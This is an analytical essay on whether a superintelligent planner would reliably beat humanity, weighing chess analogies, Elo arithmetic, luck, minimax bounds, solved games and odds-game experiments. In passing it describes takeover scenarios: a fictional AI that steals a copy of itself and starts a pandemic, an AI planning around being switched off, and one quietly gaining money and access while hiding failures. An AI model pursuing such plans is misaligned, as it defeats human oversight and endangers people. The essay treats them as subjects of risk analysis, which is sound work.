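# Would a Far Better Planner Reliably Win in the Real World?

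## The claim that the better planner wins

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe include the claim that if an AI system planned far better than people do, and its aims clashed with theirs, people would lose, much as an amateur loses to a chess engine. Such a system is usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning. Nobody has built one, so nobody can test the claim directly. Its defenders argue from examples, mostly from chess, of contests in which one side already plans much better than the other.

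Chess is a closed contest because its moves, rules and winning conditions are fixed before play starts. A war or a struggle for political power is open-ended because its moves, participants, duration and stakes can change during it. Much of the dispute is about whether a lesson from closed contests holds in open-ended ones.

### The chess argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, set out the argument in the essay *Belief in Intelligence* on 25 October 2008. He considers what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to predict Kasparov's moves or even to tell them from Mr. G's. His guess for either man would be the same, the best move he could find himself. He concludes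 that his belief in Kasparov's superiority is a belief about how the game will end. He expects the final position to be one of the many that count as wins for Kasparov, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on those positions rather than on draws or wins for Mr. G.

In Yudkowsky's second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, yet he is confident of arriving, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets. The prediction about Kasparov also depends on knowing his goal, and Yudkowsky's essay limits that knowledge to "the confines of the chess board".

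Of the two examples, only the chess game bears on whether extra skill makes an outcome more likely. Nobody is trying to stop the car, and an average driver is about as likely to reach the airport as a brilliant one. The drive shows only that an outcome can be predictable when the steps are not.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy traces the idea to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that writers could not say what minds greater than their own would do. Yampolskiy offers a short proof by contradiction: a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which the definition rules out. The proof concerns actions and gives no reason to be confident about results. To support confidence about results, he points to Deep Blue at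 chess, IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and AlphaZero at Go. Their developers could foresee only that each system would try to win, and each did, but all three were playing closed contests.

### From the chessboard to a conflict with humanity

Much of the vocabulary for this claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). His main comparison is with gorillas, which are stronger than humans but whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his sixth chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI would use strategising to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Bostrom treats the superpowers as relative to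 the other agents around, so a system could have one among unaided humans but lack it among comparable systems.

If strategic skill just means success against opposition, the better strategist wins by definition, and we learn nothing about the world from the claim. To test it, someone has to measure planning ability in some other way and then look at who wins.

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, adds that whether a lead is large enough depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also suggests that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack.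 "Winning" is therefore ambiguous, since humanity could lose to an AI that never held a decisive strategic advantage, such as one that killed most people and perished along with them.

Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, brought the chess comparison to a wider audience. The blogger titotal writes in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that Miles compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to act across a wide range of problems) to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that there was no point in working through the details of the fight. Miles was more careful in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). He said he was guaranteed to lose to AlphaGo, the Go program of the AI company DeepMind, but only within the game. AlphaGo's domain is the board, and people can switch it off or retrain it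 from outside. If an agent's domain is the whole world, it can foresee being switched off and plan around it, as it would a move in Go. Miles accepts that the real world differs from a board game, but he thinks the difference makes things worse for people.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The sixth chapter is titled *We'd Lose*. In the book's online supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* repeats the 2008 reasoning with the chess engine Stockfish 17 in place of Kasparov: its victory is easy to predict even though its moves are hard to predict. The answer then extends this reasoning beyond chess in one sentence: "So too with AIs that are predicting and steering the real world." AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports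 that the book sorts predictions into "hard calls", such as how an AI would win, and "easy calls", such as that it would win.

The book's case also rests on advantages other than planning. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AGI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work around the clock. These advantages of number and speed would help even a system that planned no better than a talented person, so their value is a separate question from the value of better planning.

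Common comparisons often mix better planning with other advantages. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book's image of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. The modern force would win even under a mediocre commander because of its weapons, so the image supports the claim about planning only if better planning would first produce the weapons. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who accepts this part of the book prefers the image of a parent and a five-year-old. The child's schemes fail because he cannot tell which traces will give him away. For example, he hides what he did with the superglue but has it all over his hands. This is much closer to a gap in planning, but the parent also owns the house, holds the keys and is several times stronger. People facing a new AI system would start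 with most of the equivalent advantages.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the inference from chess to a conflict with humanity needs four premises:

1. The AI plans better than the best humans by a wide margin.
2. Planning skill decides the contest, rather than luck or limits that both sides run into.
3. The gap in skill outweighs whatever advantage people have in resources.
4. What holds in closed contests holds in open-ended ones.

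In chess, Stockfish's results against human players are good evidence for the first two. They are no evidence that skill outweighs resources, since both sides start with the same pieces, or that chess resembles the real world.

The objection to premise 1 is that there may be little headroom between the best human performance and the best possible. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty in forecasting accumulates so fast that past a certain point further computation does not help, and infers a likely limit on how intelligent anything can be. Miles disagrees. In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Shapira summarises Miles's view as "enormous headroom above human intelligence", with humans perhaps the least intelligent species capable of a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky's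 short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* adds the physical argument that the width of the mother's hips limits the size of a human brain, which runs on about twenty watts, whereas a machine could fill a large building and draw on nuclear power.

These replies make it plausible that much better thinkers than humans are possible. They are less effective against Lawrence, whose argument is about the world being forecast rather than the forecaster's ability. His argument may be a stronger objection to premise 2. If the AI is vastly more intelligent but neither side can forecast more than a few months ahead, the extra intelligence helps little in any struggle that depends on later events.

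titotal's objection is to premise 3. As an amateur, titotal repeatedly beat the chess engine Stockfish when it started without its queen. People might likewise have such a large lead in weapons, electricity and computing hardware that no plan could overcome it. Kraus adds that people could also tighten security at AI companies and laboratories, and use cheap language models to continuously check another system's outputs and memory for signs of malice.

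Kasparov himself is among those who dispute premise 4. Kasparov (2017) wrote that chess has strict rules and a clear goal, whereas business, education and investing lack "such a tidy, deterministic framework". Kraus adds that a chess game has two players, but by the time a superintelligence exists there could be billions of capable AI agents besides the billions of people, many of them with reason to stop any one agent from taking over. Neither point is enough to tell which side the difference favours. Even titotal grants that secret information, new technology and betrayal, all absent from chess, would tend to help the more intelligent party.

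*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* describes a visiting International Master who tells a conceited amateur that the amateur can teach him nothing about chess, though surely a great deal about other things. The possibilities of chess are "not as wide as the Earth", he says, and in that smaller universe one player can be "just better" than another. The story thus implies, perhaps unintentionally, that being better in every respect is easier in a small world than in a large one. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by defining a superintelligence as one that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. That definition makes premise 1 more demanding, but it does not show that skill at every mental task would settle a contest in which other things also count.

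### How strong a claim a risk argument needs

"The better planner would win" can mean that it could win, that it probably would, or that it is certain to. People switch between these meanings, and the evidence for each differs. Part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself from its makers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Such a story can support the claim that a better planner could win. As The Argument notes, the book does not claim that events would follow this script, only that the smartest entity around would have many routes open to it. Kraus replies that each obstacle Sable gets past is also a place where more careful people might have stopped it. That is a fair objection to the claim that a better planner is certain to win, but it doesn't refute the claim that one could.

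The case for taking precautions requires only that an AI could win, provided the chance is not negligible. Kraus, who finds the book's thesis unproven, still writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Small chances also add up. If each of a hundred independent attempts had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, though, because people who survived one would prepare for the next. An AI also would not have to win every contest on the way. A character in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* doubts that taking over the world would require beating every human at everything every time.

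The claim that the better planner "would probably win" a conflict with people matters to a different argument. That argument holds that alignment, the work of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, has to succeed before anyone builds a superintelligence, because people cannot count on correcting their mistakes afterwards. If people would usually win such a conflict, building a misaligned system would more often be a terrible accident they could learn from.

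Only the most confident forecasts of AI catastrophe require the better planner to be almost certain to win. Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. If that could happen only through someone building an AI that turns against people and then defeats them, each of those three steps must have a probability of at least 99.5 per cent. Someone who gave each step 90 per cent would arrive at about 73 per cent, which is still alarming.

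Kraus and The Argument both separate the question of whether an AI would want a conflict from the question of who would win one. They are right to, because the chess argument predicts that a strong planner will reach its goal but not what that goal will be. A system with goals compatible with human survival would presumably reach those too. The reviewer in The Argument agrees that a superintelligence with long-term goals of its own and no concern for people could destroy them, but thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about whether a superintelligence must have such goals.

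### From a skill gap to an expected score

Chess players have an exact rule for turning a difference in skill into a forecast. Each player has an Elo rating, a number for playing strength. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* has a case with a small gap: a player rated 2330 who meets an International Master rated 2400 can expect a 40-60 split, and the formula with *d* = 70 gives the master 0.60. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. A gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Put another way, the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's is 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800, and every further 400 points multiplies it by ten. The score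 creeps towards 1 and never gets there.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the probability of winning. A player who wins 91 games in a hundred and loses nine has a score of 0.91, and so does a player who wins 82 and draws 18. An opponent who only needs to avoid defeat does so 9 times against the first player and 18 times against the second. In a conflict where humanity would survive a stalemate, the number that matters is the share of outright wins, which the formula does not give.

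Win probabilities calculated from ratings become less reliable when the gap is very large. titotal, rated about 1100, calculates a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853, and a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish 14, whose estimated rating is 3549, but warns that such estimates are crude. In practice, beating Carlsen would depend on whether he was drunk, and beating Stockfish on stumbling across a bug. With a gap this large, the weaker side's remaining chance comes almost entirely from events outside the game. In an open-ended contest, events such as software faults and power cuts are part of the contest, and either side can try to cause them.

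The formula also applies to players who meet under the same rules with equal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that AlphaZero's estimated rating of about 3500 assumes a symmetrical start, and estimates that a grandmaster should reliably beat it if it played without its queen. Ratings work only because chess results are mostly transitive, meaning that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. A character in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* observes that this did not have to be true. Chess players know it is true from the results of a great many games between players of every strength. No comparable record exists of conflicts between humanity and a far better planner, so there is no rating gap to put into the formula.

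## Contests where chance or a best possible result limits skill

How much greater skill helps depends on the contest. A grandmaster beats a beginner at chess practically every time. At poker, a much better player can easily lose money to a worse one over an evening, because the result depends so much on the cards. At noughts and crosses, a grandmaster and a bright ten-year-old will draw every game, because both can find the best possible moves. If a conflict between people and a superintelligence resembled poker or noughts and crosses more than chess, better planning would help the superintelligence less.

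### How luck fades as a contest gets longer

Take a contest made up of rounds, in which each round moves the lead towards one player or the other and whoever leads at the end wins. Luck makes the result of a round vary, and the better player gains on average 0.1 of a standard deviation of that variation per round. After *n* rounds the better player's expected lead is 0.1*n* standard deviations. If luck in one round is independent of luck in the next, good and bad luck partly cancel, so the spread of the total grows only with the square root of *n*. With normally distributed luck, the chance that the better player is ahead is

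$$P_n = \Phi\left(\frac{0.1\,n}{\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. After one round the chance is 0.54, hardly better than a coin toss. After 100 rounds it is 0.84, and after 1,000 it is 0.999.

The chance of winning depends on the edge multiplied by the square root of the number of rounds, so making the edge ten times larger helps as much as playing a hundred times as many rounds. Raising the edge from a tenth of a standard deviation to one standard deviation gives the better side a 0.84 chance of winning a single round, and an edge of three gives 0.999. Someone who expects a superintelligence to plan enormously better than people can therefore accept that the conflict would be short and still expect it to win. This argument fails where planning cannot affect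 the luck. If a fair coin settled half of all conflicts, the better side could win at most 75 per cent of them.

The luck in a war's many thousands of decisions often has a common source, such as a hard winter, a change of government in an allied country or a mistaken assumption behind the whole plan. It therefore averages out less than the luck in a long match with independent rounds. If the luck in any two rounds has a correlation of just 0.01, the better player's chance of winning after 1,000 rounds drops from 0.999 to 0.83, and no number of further rounds will raise it much above 0.84.

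A conflict can also end long before the thousandth round because one side has lost too much to continue. Suppose luck is again independent from round to round, and the contest stops as soon as either player is three standard deviations ahead. The better player then wins about two times in three. If the contest stops only when a player is ten standard deviations ahead, the better player wins about nine times in ten.

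The number of separate chances each side gets and the size of the loss it can survive are therefore better guides to how much luck matters than the number of decisions in a conflict. An AI that made one attempt to seize power, and could not recover if it failed, would be playing something close to a single round. An AI that spent years earning money and gaining access, and dropped whatever failed, might be playing hundreds, provided its failures did not alert anyone. The second contest favours the better planner much more, even if the gap in ability is the same.

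### How much luck there is in ordinary games

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, estimated how much luck matters in games that people actually play. They did this partly because many countries ban or restrict games that depend mainly on chance, but courts have no agreed way to identify them.

Duersch and his co-authors gave every player in each dataset an Elo rating, starting at zero. After each match, a player's rating moved up or down in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score. They chose the size of these adjustments separately for each game to best predict results. They then used the standard deviation of the ratings as their measure of skill, because ratings spread out when the same people keep winning but stay near zero in a game of pure luck, where past results predict nothing.

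To define "mainly chance", they created an artificial game by taking 4.25 million tournament chess games and replacing a random half of the results with random outcomes, keeping draws as common as in real chess. Any game with a narrower spread of ratings than this "50%-chess" counted as mainly chance. The table gives some of their results for players with at least 25 matches. Its last column shows how many matches a player one standard deviation better than the opponent must play to have a 75 per cent chance of winning more than half of them.

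| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Expected score of a 99th-percentile player against a 1st-percentile player | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 278.9 | 83.3% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Tennis | 218.8 | 77.9% | 99.7% | 1 |
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 99.3% | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 44.9 | 56.4% | 79.4% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 24.8 | 53.6% | 68.6% | 89 |
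| Two-player poker | 22.9 | 53.3% | 66.9% | 105 |

Skill mattered about as much in poker as in chess with three in four results replaced by coin flips. Each poker "match" was a whole small tournament, played until one person held all the chips, so a good deal of luck remained even after many hands.

Yet some people make a living from poker. Duersch and colleagues give two reasons. Professionals play a huge number of matches, often several at once, so a small edge adds up. They also look for weak opponents. In the poker data, the average gap between two players in a match was 1.32 standard deviations of the ratings, compared with 0.66 in chess, where players mostly meet people of similar strength. An AI that could choose its own contests could use both methods, but neither would help in a single contest it could not avoid.

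The spread of ratings measures how much existing players differ, which is not quite the same as how much skill can achieve. Adults playing noughts and crosses would all have nearly the same rating, although the game involves no luck. The ranking also depends on who is in the data. The Go games came from a public website and the chess games from a tournament database, so part of Go's lead over chess may come from a wider mix of players. A player far stronger than anyone in the data could also have an advantage that these ratings do not show. By 2015, researchers had built a nearly perfect player for one form of poker.

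### The most that any opponent can win

A payoff is bounded if it has a maximum that no play, however good, can exceed. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that a large class of contests has a bound of this kind. The theorem covers two-player games that are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, and in which each player has a finite list of strategies. Players may pick from their lists at random, with whatever probabilities they like. Let *A* be the table of payoffs to the first player, *x* the first player's probabilities and *y* the second player's. Then

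$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\mathsf T} A\, y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\mathsf T} A\, y \;=\; v$$

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee by choosing probabilities, whatever the reply. The right side is the lowest average payoff the second player can hold the first player to. By the theorem, the two amounts are equal, and this amount, *v*, is called the value of the game. A second player who uses the right *y* will concede no more than *v* on average to any opponent.

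Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show a coin, and the first wins a pound if the coins match and loses a pound if they differ. If the second player tosses a fair coin and shows the result, and the first shows heads with probability *q*, the coins match with probability ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½. The first player therefore expects ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, whatever *q* is. Even an opponent who knew everything about the second player's character and habits would expect to gain nothing, as long as it could not predict or tamper with the coin. Someone who tries to choose "at random" without a coin lacks this protection, because people fall into patterns that a good opponent can learn. The drawback of tossing the coin is that the second player also expects to gain nothing, even against a bad player.

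A player's best possible result can also be a loss. In Go-Moku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the first player can force a win, so the second can lose even with perfect play. If a conflict with a superintelligence had a value, that value might be a defeat for humanity. The conflict might also have no value, because the theorem that guarantees one depends on finite lists of strategies. The mathematicians Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a zero-sum game with infinitely many strategies that has no value.

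### Games that computers have solved

For some popular games, researchers have worked out the result of perfect play and a way to achieve it. Noughts and crosses has only 765 different positions, and, as the reporter Kenneth Chang wrote in 2007, its ideal strategy is already a fixed set of rules. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a child who follows them.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers, or draughts, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 500 billion billion positions. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. Other programs searched forwards from the start until the lines of play that mattered reached these positions. This produced a strategy that never loses, whichever colour it plays.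 The proof covers play from the normal starting position and does not give the best move in every position that could arise.

Some people had come close to perfect play without a computer. Marion Tinsley, whom the checkers researchers consider the greatest player ever, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1992 he narrowly beat their program Chinook in a match for the world championship. Even a perfect opponent could have beaten Tinsley only in the rare games where he blundered. By 1996, however, Chinook was much stronger than every living player, so most people could still easily lose at checkers even though perfect play leads to a draw.

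Poker is harder to solve because players cannot see each other's cards. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) announced a solution for the smallest version that people play competitively, which has two players and fixed bet sizes. The researchers' program, Cepheus, played against itself and repeatedly shifted towards choices that would have worked out better. They tested the result by its exploitability, the average amount it would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. Cepheus would lose 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. Someone who played this ideal opponent's strategy perfectly for twelve hours a day over seventy years would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of being behind at the end, so the researchers call the game "essentially" solved.

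In the extended version of 2017, Bowling and colleagues reported how visitors to their website had done against Cepheus. To separate skill from luck, they used half of each regular visitor's hands to rank the visitors and the other half to measure their losses. The top fifth lost 0.087 big blinds per hand. That is a heavy defeat by poker standards, since professionals commonly hope to win about 0.05 per hand from a weaker player. But it is tiny compared with the luck in a hand, which has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Cepheus's edge is therefore 0.087/5, or 0.0174 of a standard deviation, less than a fifth of the edge in the example with rounds. The same formula gives Cepheus a 0.57 chance of being ahead after 100 hands, 0.71 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 10,000. A nearly perfect player would need about fifty hours at the table to be reasonably sure of beating these visitors.

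A player's losses to Cepheus can greatly understate how much it could lose to another opponent. Polaris, a program that narrowly beat professional players in a 2008 match, loses only 22 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, but would lose 235 thousandths to the opponent best suited to beat it. Cepheus misses about nine-tenths of those possible winnings because it is built to be unbeatable and never adjusts to an opponent's mistakes. A far better planner that studied its opponent could win much more than Cepheus does, but it would risk exposing mistakes of its own. No one knows how exploitable human players are, but there is no reason to think they are less exploitable than Polaris.

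### Draws between the best chess engines

Nobody has solved chess. It has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to stay unsolved for a long time. The main evidence of a ceiling on skill is that the best chess engines so often draw with one another. The Top Chess Engine Championship ends each season with a long match between two leading programs. According to the news site Chessdom, Stockfish has won eighteen of these matches that ran to 100 games, and the runner-up scored between 40 and 49.5 points each time. In Seasons 14 and 16, played in 2018 and 2019, 81 of the 100 games in each match were draws.

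By Season 29, which ended in April 2026, the number of draws had fallen to 36. The drop probably came from lopsided starting positions rather than from engines finding a lot of new room for skill. Stockfish won 14 games and lost 5 in Season 16, and won 41 and lost 23 in Season 29. If it had simply pulled away from the others, its losses should have fallen, whereas lopsided positions produce more wins for both engines. Because engines this strong draw nearly every game that starts level, organisers impose opening moves that already give White or Black an advantage and have each engine play both sides.

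Checkers tournaments have the same problem and a similar remedy. Players consider the standard starting position "boring", so the organisers draw the first three moves at random. In both games, people changed the starting positions because top players drew too often, so the fall in engine draws is weak evidence about how much better than Stockfish anyone could be. The earlier figure of 81 is more informative, but still only suggestive, because two players can draw often by making equally small mistakes.

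Players of nearly equal skill sometimes beat each other. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games to the Stockfish of its day, and takes this as evidence that superhuman skill is not omnipotence. But Stockfish was also a superhuman engine, so its wins give people no reason to expect that they could win 2 per cent of the time.

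### A ceiling helps only those who are near it

The minimax theorem's guarantee helps only a player who has found the right strategy. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts suspect, then there is a strategy that would let Magnus Carlsen draw every game against Stockfish. But he doesn't know it, so he would lose nearly all of them.

The same essay points out that AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and played for the same things as human players do, such as control of the centre and the safety of the king. It found no secret shortcut to victory, but was more consistent and more accurate. So human experts can understand a contest correctly in outline, with few big surprises left in it, and still be hopelessly outplayed. Showing that people already understand the main principles of strategy or diplomacy doesn't show that there is little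 room to outperform them.

A better player need not be perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post, gives Stockfish a rating of about 3700 against a human record of 2882, which implies that Stockfish would score about 100 points for every point scored by Carlsen at his best. According to the post, Carlsen's point would almost certainly come from two draws. The post also describes a position that a beginner can judge better than the engine. White has extra pieces but cannot break through Black's defence, which is called a fortress, so Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Stockfish rates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point at which the rules declare a draw, after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

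The author infers that an AI could have weaknesses obvious to any person and still defeat humanity. According to one of the comments, Stockfish still has the weakness because its developers accept a change only if it does well in a long series of test games, and fortresses are so rare that code for recognising them has not usually been worth the added complexity. The author suspects a deeper flaw, since people can also solve some composed puzzles, hundreds of moves long, that engines cannot.

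The chess example shows that a program can be dominant and still have obvious blind spots. This is enough to support the claim that a flawed AI could win, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a single blind spot would save people. But the reply depends on the blind spot rarely coming up in play. In chess, a human can seldom steer the game into a fortress before losing, whereas Go programs have turned out to have weaknesses that opponents can reach on purpose. The post gives no reason to expect that an AI's weaknesses in a real conflict would be harmless.

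### Ismail's impossibility theorem

The economist Mehmet Ismail has tried to prove that some protection of the minimax kind holds far more generally. He first circulated his result in 2022 and calls it a no-go theorem. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) explains it for general readers. Ismail starts by observing that AI systems had reached superhuman performance only in zero-sum games. Most economic and social dealings are "general-sum", which means that both sides can gain or both can lose, and it is often unclear what winning would be. He thinks a machine should be called general only if it also outperforms people in those games.

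He then makes four assumptions about a person playing against a machine:

1. The person is rational.
2. The machine cannot predict what the person will do.
3. The person has access to the machine's strategy.
4. The machine is superhuman in the general sense.

The theorem is that any three of the four can be true together, but not all four. If the first three are true, no superhuman general machine can exist. Ismail concludes that policymakers should limit machines' access to some kinds of data about people, so that people stay unpredictable, and should give selected researchers access to the most capable systems.

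In a zero-sum game, a machine cannot expect more than the value of the game against a person who knows the probabilities with which it will choose its moves and can work out the most damaging reply. In matching pennies that value is zero, so we cannot assume both that the person can do this and that the machine will outperform them.

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it offers people little safety. Stockfish is open-source, so anyone can read exactly how it chooses its moves, yet people still lose to it. A person can use the third assumption only if they understand the strategy well enough to calculate the best reply, and the first assumption is that they can do the calculation. Together, these assumptions give the person the ability that people are supposed to lack. King's College London accepts in its account that a machine might outperform a person who cannot understand its strategy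 or choose the best action.

In general-sum games, even a perfect reply can leave a person badly off. Suppose a person and a machine drive straight at each other. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. A person who is certain that the machine will drive straight should swerve, and so loses 1. Knowing the machine's strategy does not prevent this loss, and a machine making a credible threat would reveal its strategy anyway.

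The theorem also rules out only a machine that could outperform people in *every* game. It allows for a machine that breaks even at matching pennies and wins every war. People who fear a superintelligence worry about a few particular contests, and a proof that people could match it in some other contest is irrelevant to those.

### What would show that a real contest has little headroom

The strongest evidence would be a calculation like the one for poker. It would require listing everything each side could do, assigning a payoff to every outcome, and finding a strategy that loses little even to an ideal opponent. Someone would then have to show that people could accept this result and that those actually in charge would play close to the strategy. They might not, because a country's best strategist may not be the one making its decisions, just as Tinsley's record at checkers did not protect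 the average player.

No one can write down a war in this way, so evidence about war has to be indirect. Close results between the best existing players would be weak evidence that they are near the best possible play. The leading poker programs in the annual computer competition used to beat each other by tiny margins, which suggested that they were all approaching perfect play, but when researchers found a way to calculate exploitability, it differed widely between programs. The University of Alberta's 2009 entry lost less to Cepheus than the group's 2008 programs had. However, its exploitability was 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 267 for the 2008 entry, so an opponent that knew its weaknesses could beat it more easily. Evenly matched human generals or negotiators could likewise all be far below what is possible.

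A better sign of a low ceiling would be that the best forecasters, commanders or negotiators got no better results than merely competent ones, over enough separate cases for luck to cancel out. This would be some evidence, but only about the range of skill that people have. A comment under the AlphaZero essay points out that the conclusion depends heavily on which game one generalises from. A perfect noughts-and-crosses program cannot beat a careful child, while chess and Go programs are far better than any human. The commenter suggests that greater ability helps more when there is more room for strategy. The real world has more room for strategy than Go, but it also involves a lot of luck, and these three games involve none. The comparison is therefore a reason to doubt that the ceiling is low, but it does not settle how often the better planner would win.

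The real contests most like the poker calculation are in security. Bowling and colleagues mention systems based on game theory that schedule airport checkpoints, air marshals and coastguard patrols. A planner can list the targets and the routes to them, choose patrols at random with the right probabilities, and calculate the most that an attacker who knew those probabilities could expect to gain. That limit holds however clever the attacker is, but it does not cover routes the planner failed to think of.

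## How much extra resources are worth against better play

Randomised patrols limit what even a brilliant attacker can expect to gain, but the limit depends on the number of guards. In most conflicts, a side that plans worse can at least partly make up for it with more resources. People can measure how much more it needs in chess, because strong players have long played weaker ones in odds games, where the stronger player starts without some pieces. If the two players score equally in these games, the missing pieces are worth as much as the gap in skill.

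### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, whose rating is about 1100, played Stockfish 14 at its strongest setting on the free chess site Lichess, where it took about a second over each move. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. With two bishops missing, each side won two games out of four. With a rook missing, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before managing a draw, and needed some 30 more to win one, a success rate of about 2 per cent. With only a knight missing, titotal lost every time.

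These are small samples. A player whose true chance of winning was anywhere from 55 per cent to nearly 100 could win nine games out of ten, and the four games with a two-bishop handicap show little except that either side can win. But under the rating formula, titotal's chance of winning without a handicap was about one in a million, so even a rough result shows an enormous effect. Titotal estimated that the extra queen made a player rated 1100 as hard to beat as one rated 3900.

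titotal's method was to avoid bad blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. titotal began with 39 points against 30, which is 30 per cent more. Once all the knights and bishops had gone, it was 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook was much less useful because a rook usually sits in the corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had won back most of the lead.

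titotal offers this as a reply to Robert Miles, whose reasoning would have made it "obvious" that Stockfish wins without its queen. titotal concludes that a big enough lead in resources can beat any plan, and that people helped by a less intelligent AI they can control might defeat a more intelligent one they can't. titotal doesn't claim to know how large the imbalance would have to be, except that 30 per cent more people would be far too few.

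One reader of the post pointed to video games where humans are the better planners. Designers of strategy games often give the computer player large extra resources at higher difficulty levels, and experienced people still reliably beat it.

A more damaging objection is that Stockfish wasn't designed to play without a queen. It searches for the move that does best against the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against correct play, so its search does little to favor a move that an amateur would probably answer wrongly. titotal partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by setting traps for a particular opponent. The experiment therefore measured what a queen is worth against a planner that doesn't adapt to its opponent.

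### Engines built to play with fewer pieces

Volunteers have since built engines for this purpose by adapting Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero. Anyone can play against these engines on Lichess, and by December 2025 they had played more than a million games.

The strictest test was a tournament for strong players, with prize money, at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. The human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at the speed of a fast game and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which is how a player rated 2321 would be expected to score. Most of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old,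 and young players are often better than their ratings.

Lichess uses Stockfish to score the accuracy of each player's moves. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela Chess Zero concludes that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. But the winners' high scores are partly due to how Lichess calculates accuracy, which is based on how much each move reduces the player's winning chances. Someone who starts with a won position and keeps it will score close to 100 almost automatically. The losses at 90 to 92 per cent are better evidence, because they show how few mistakes an extra rook makes up for.

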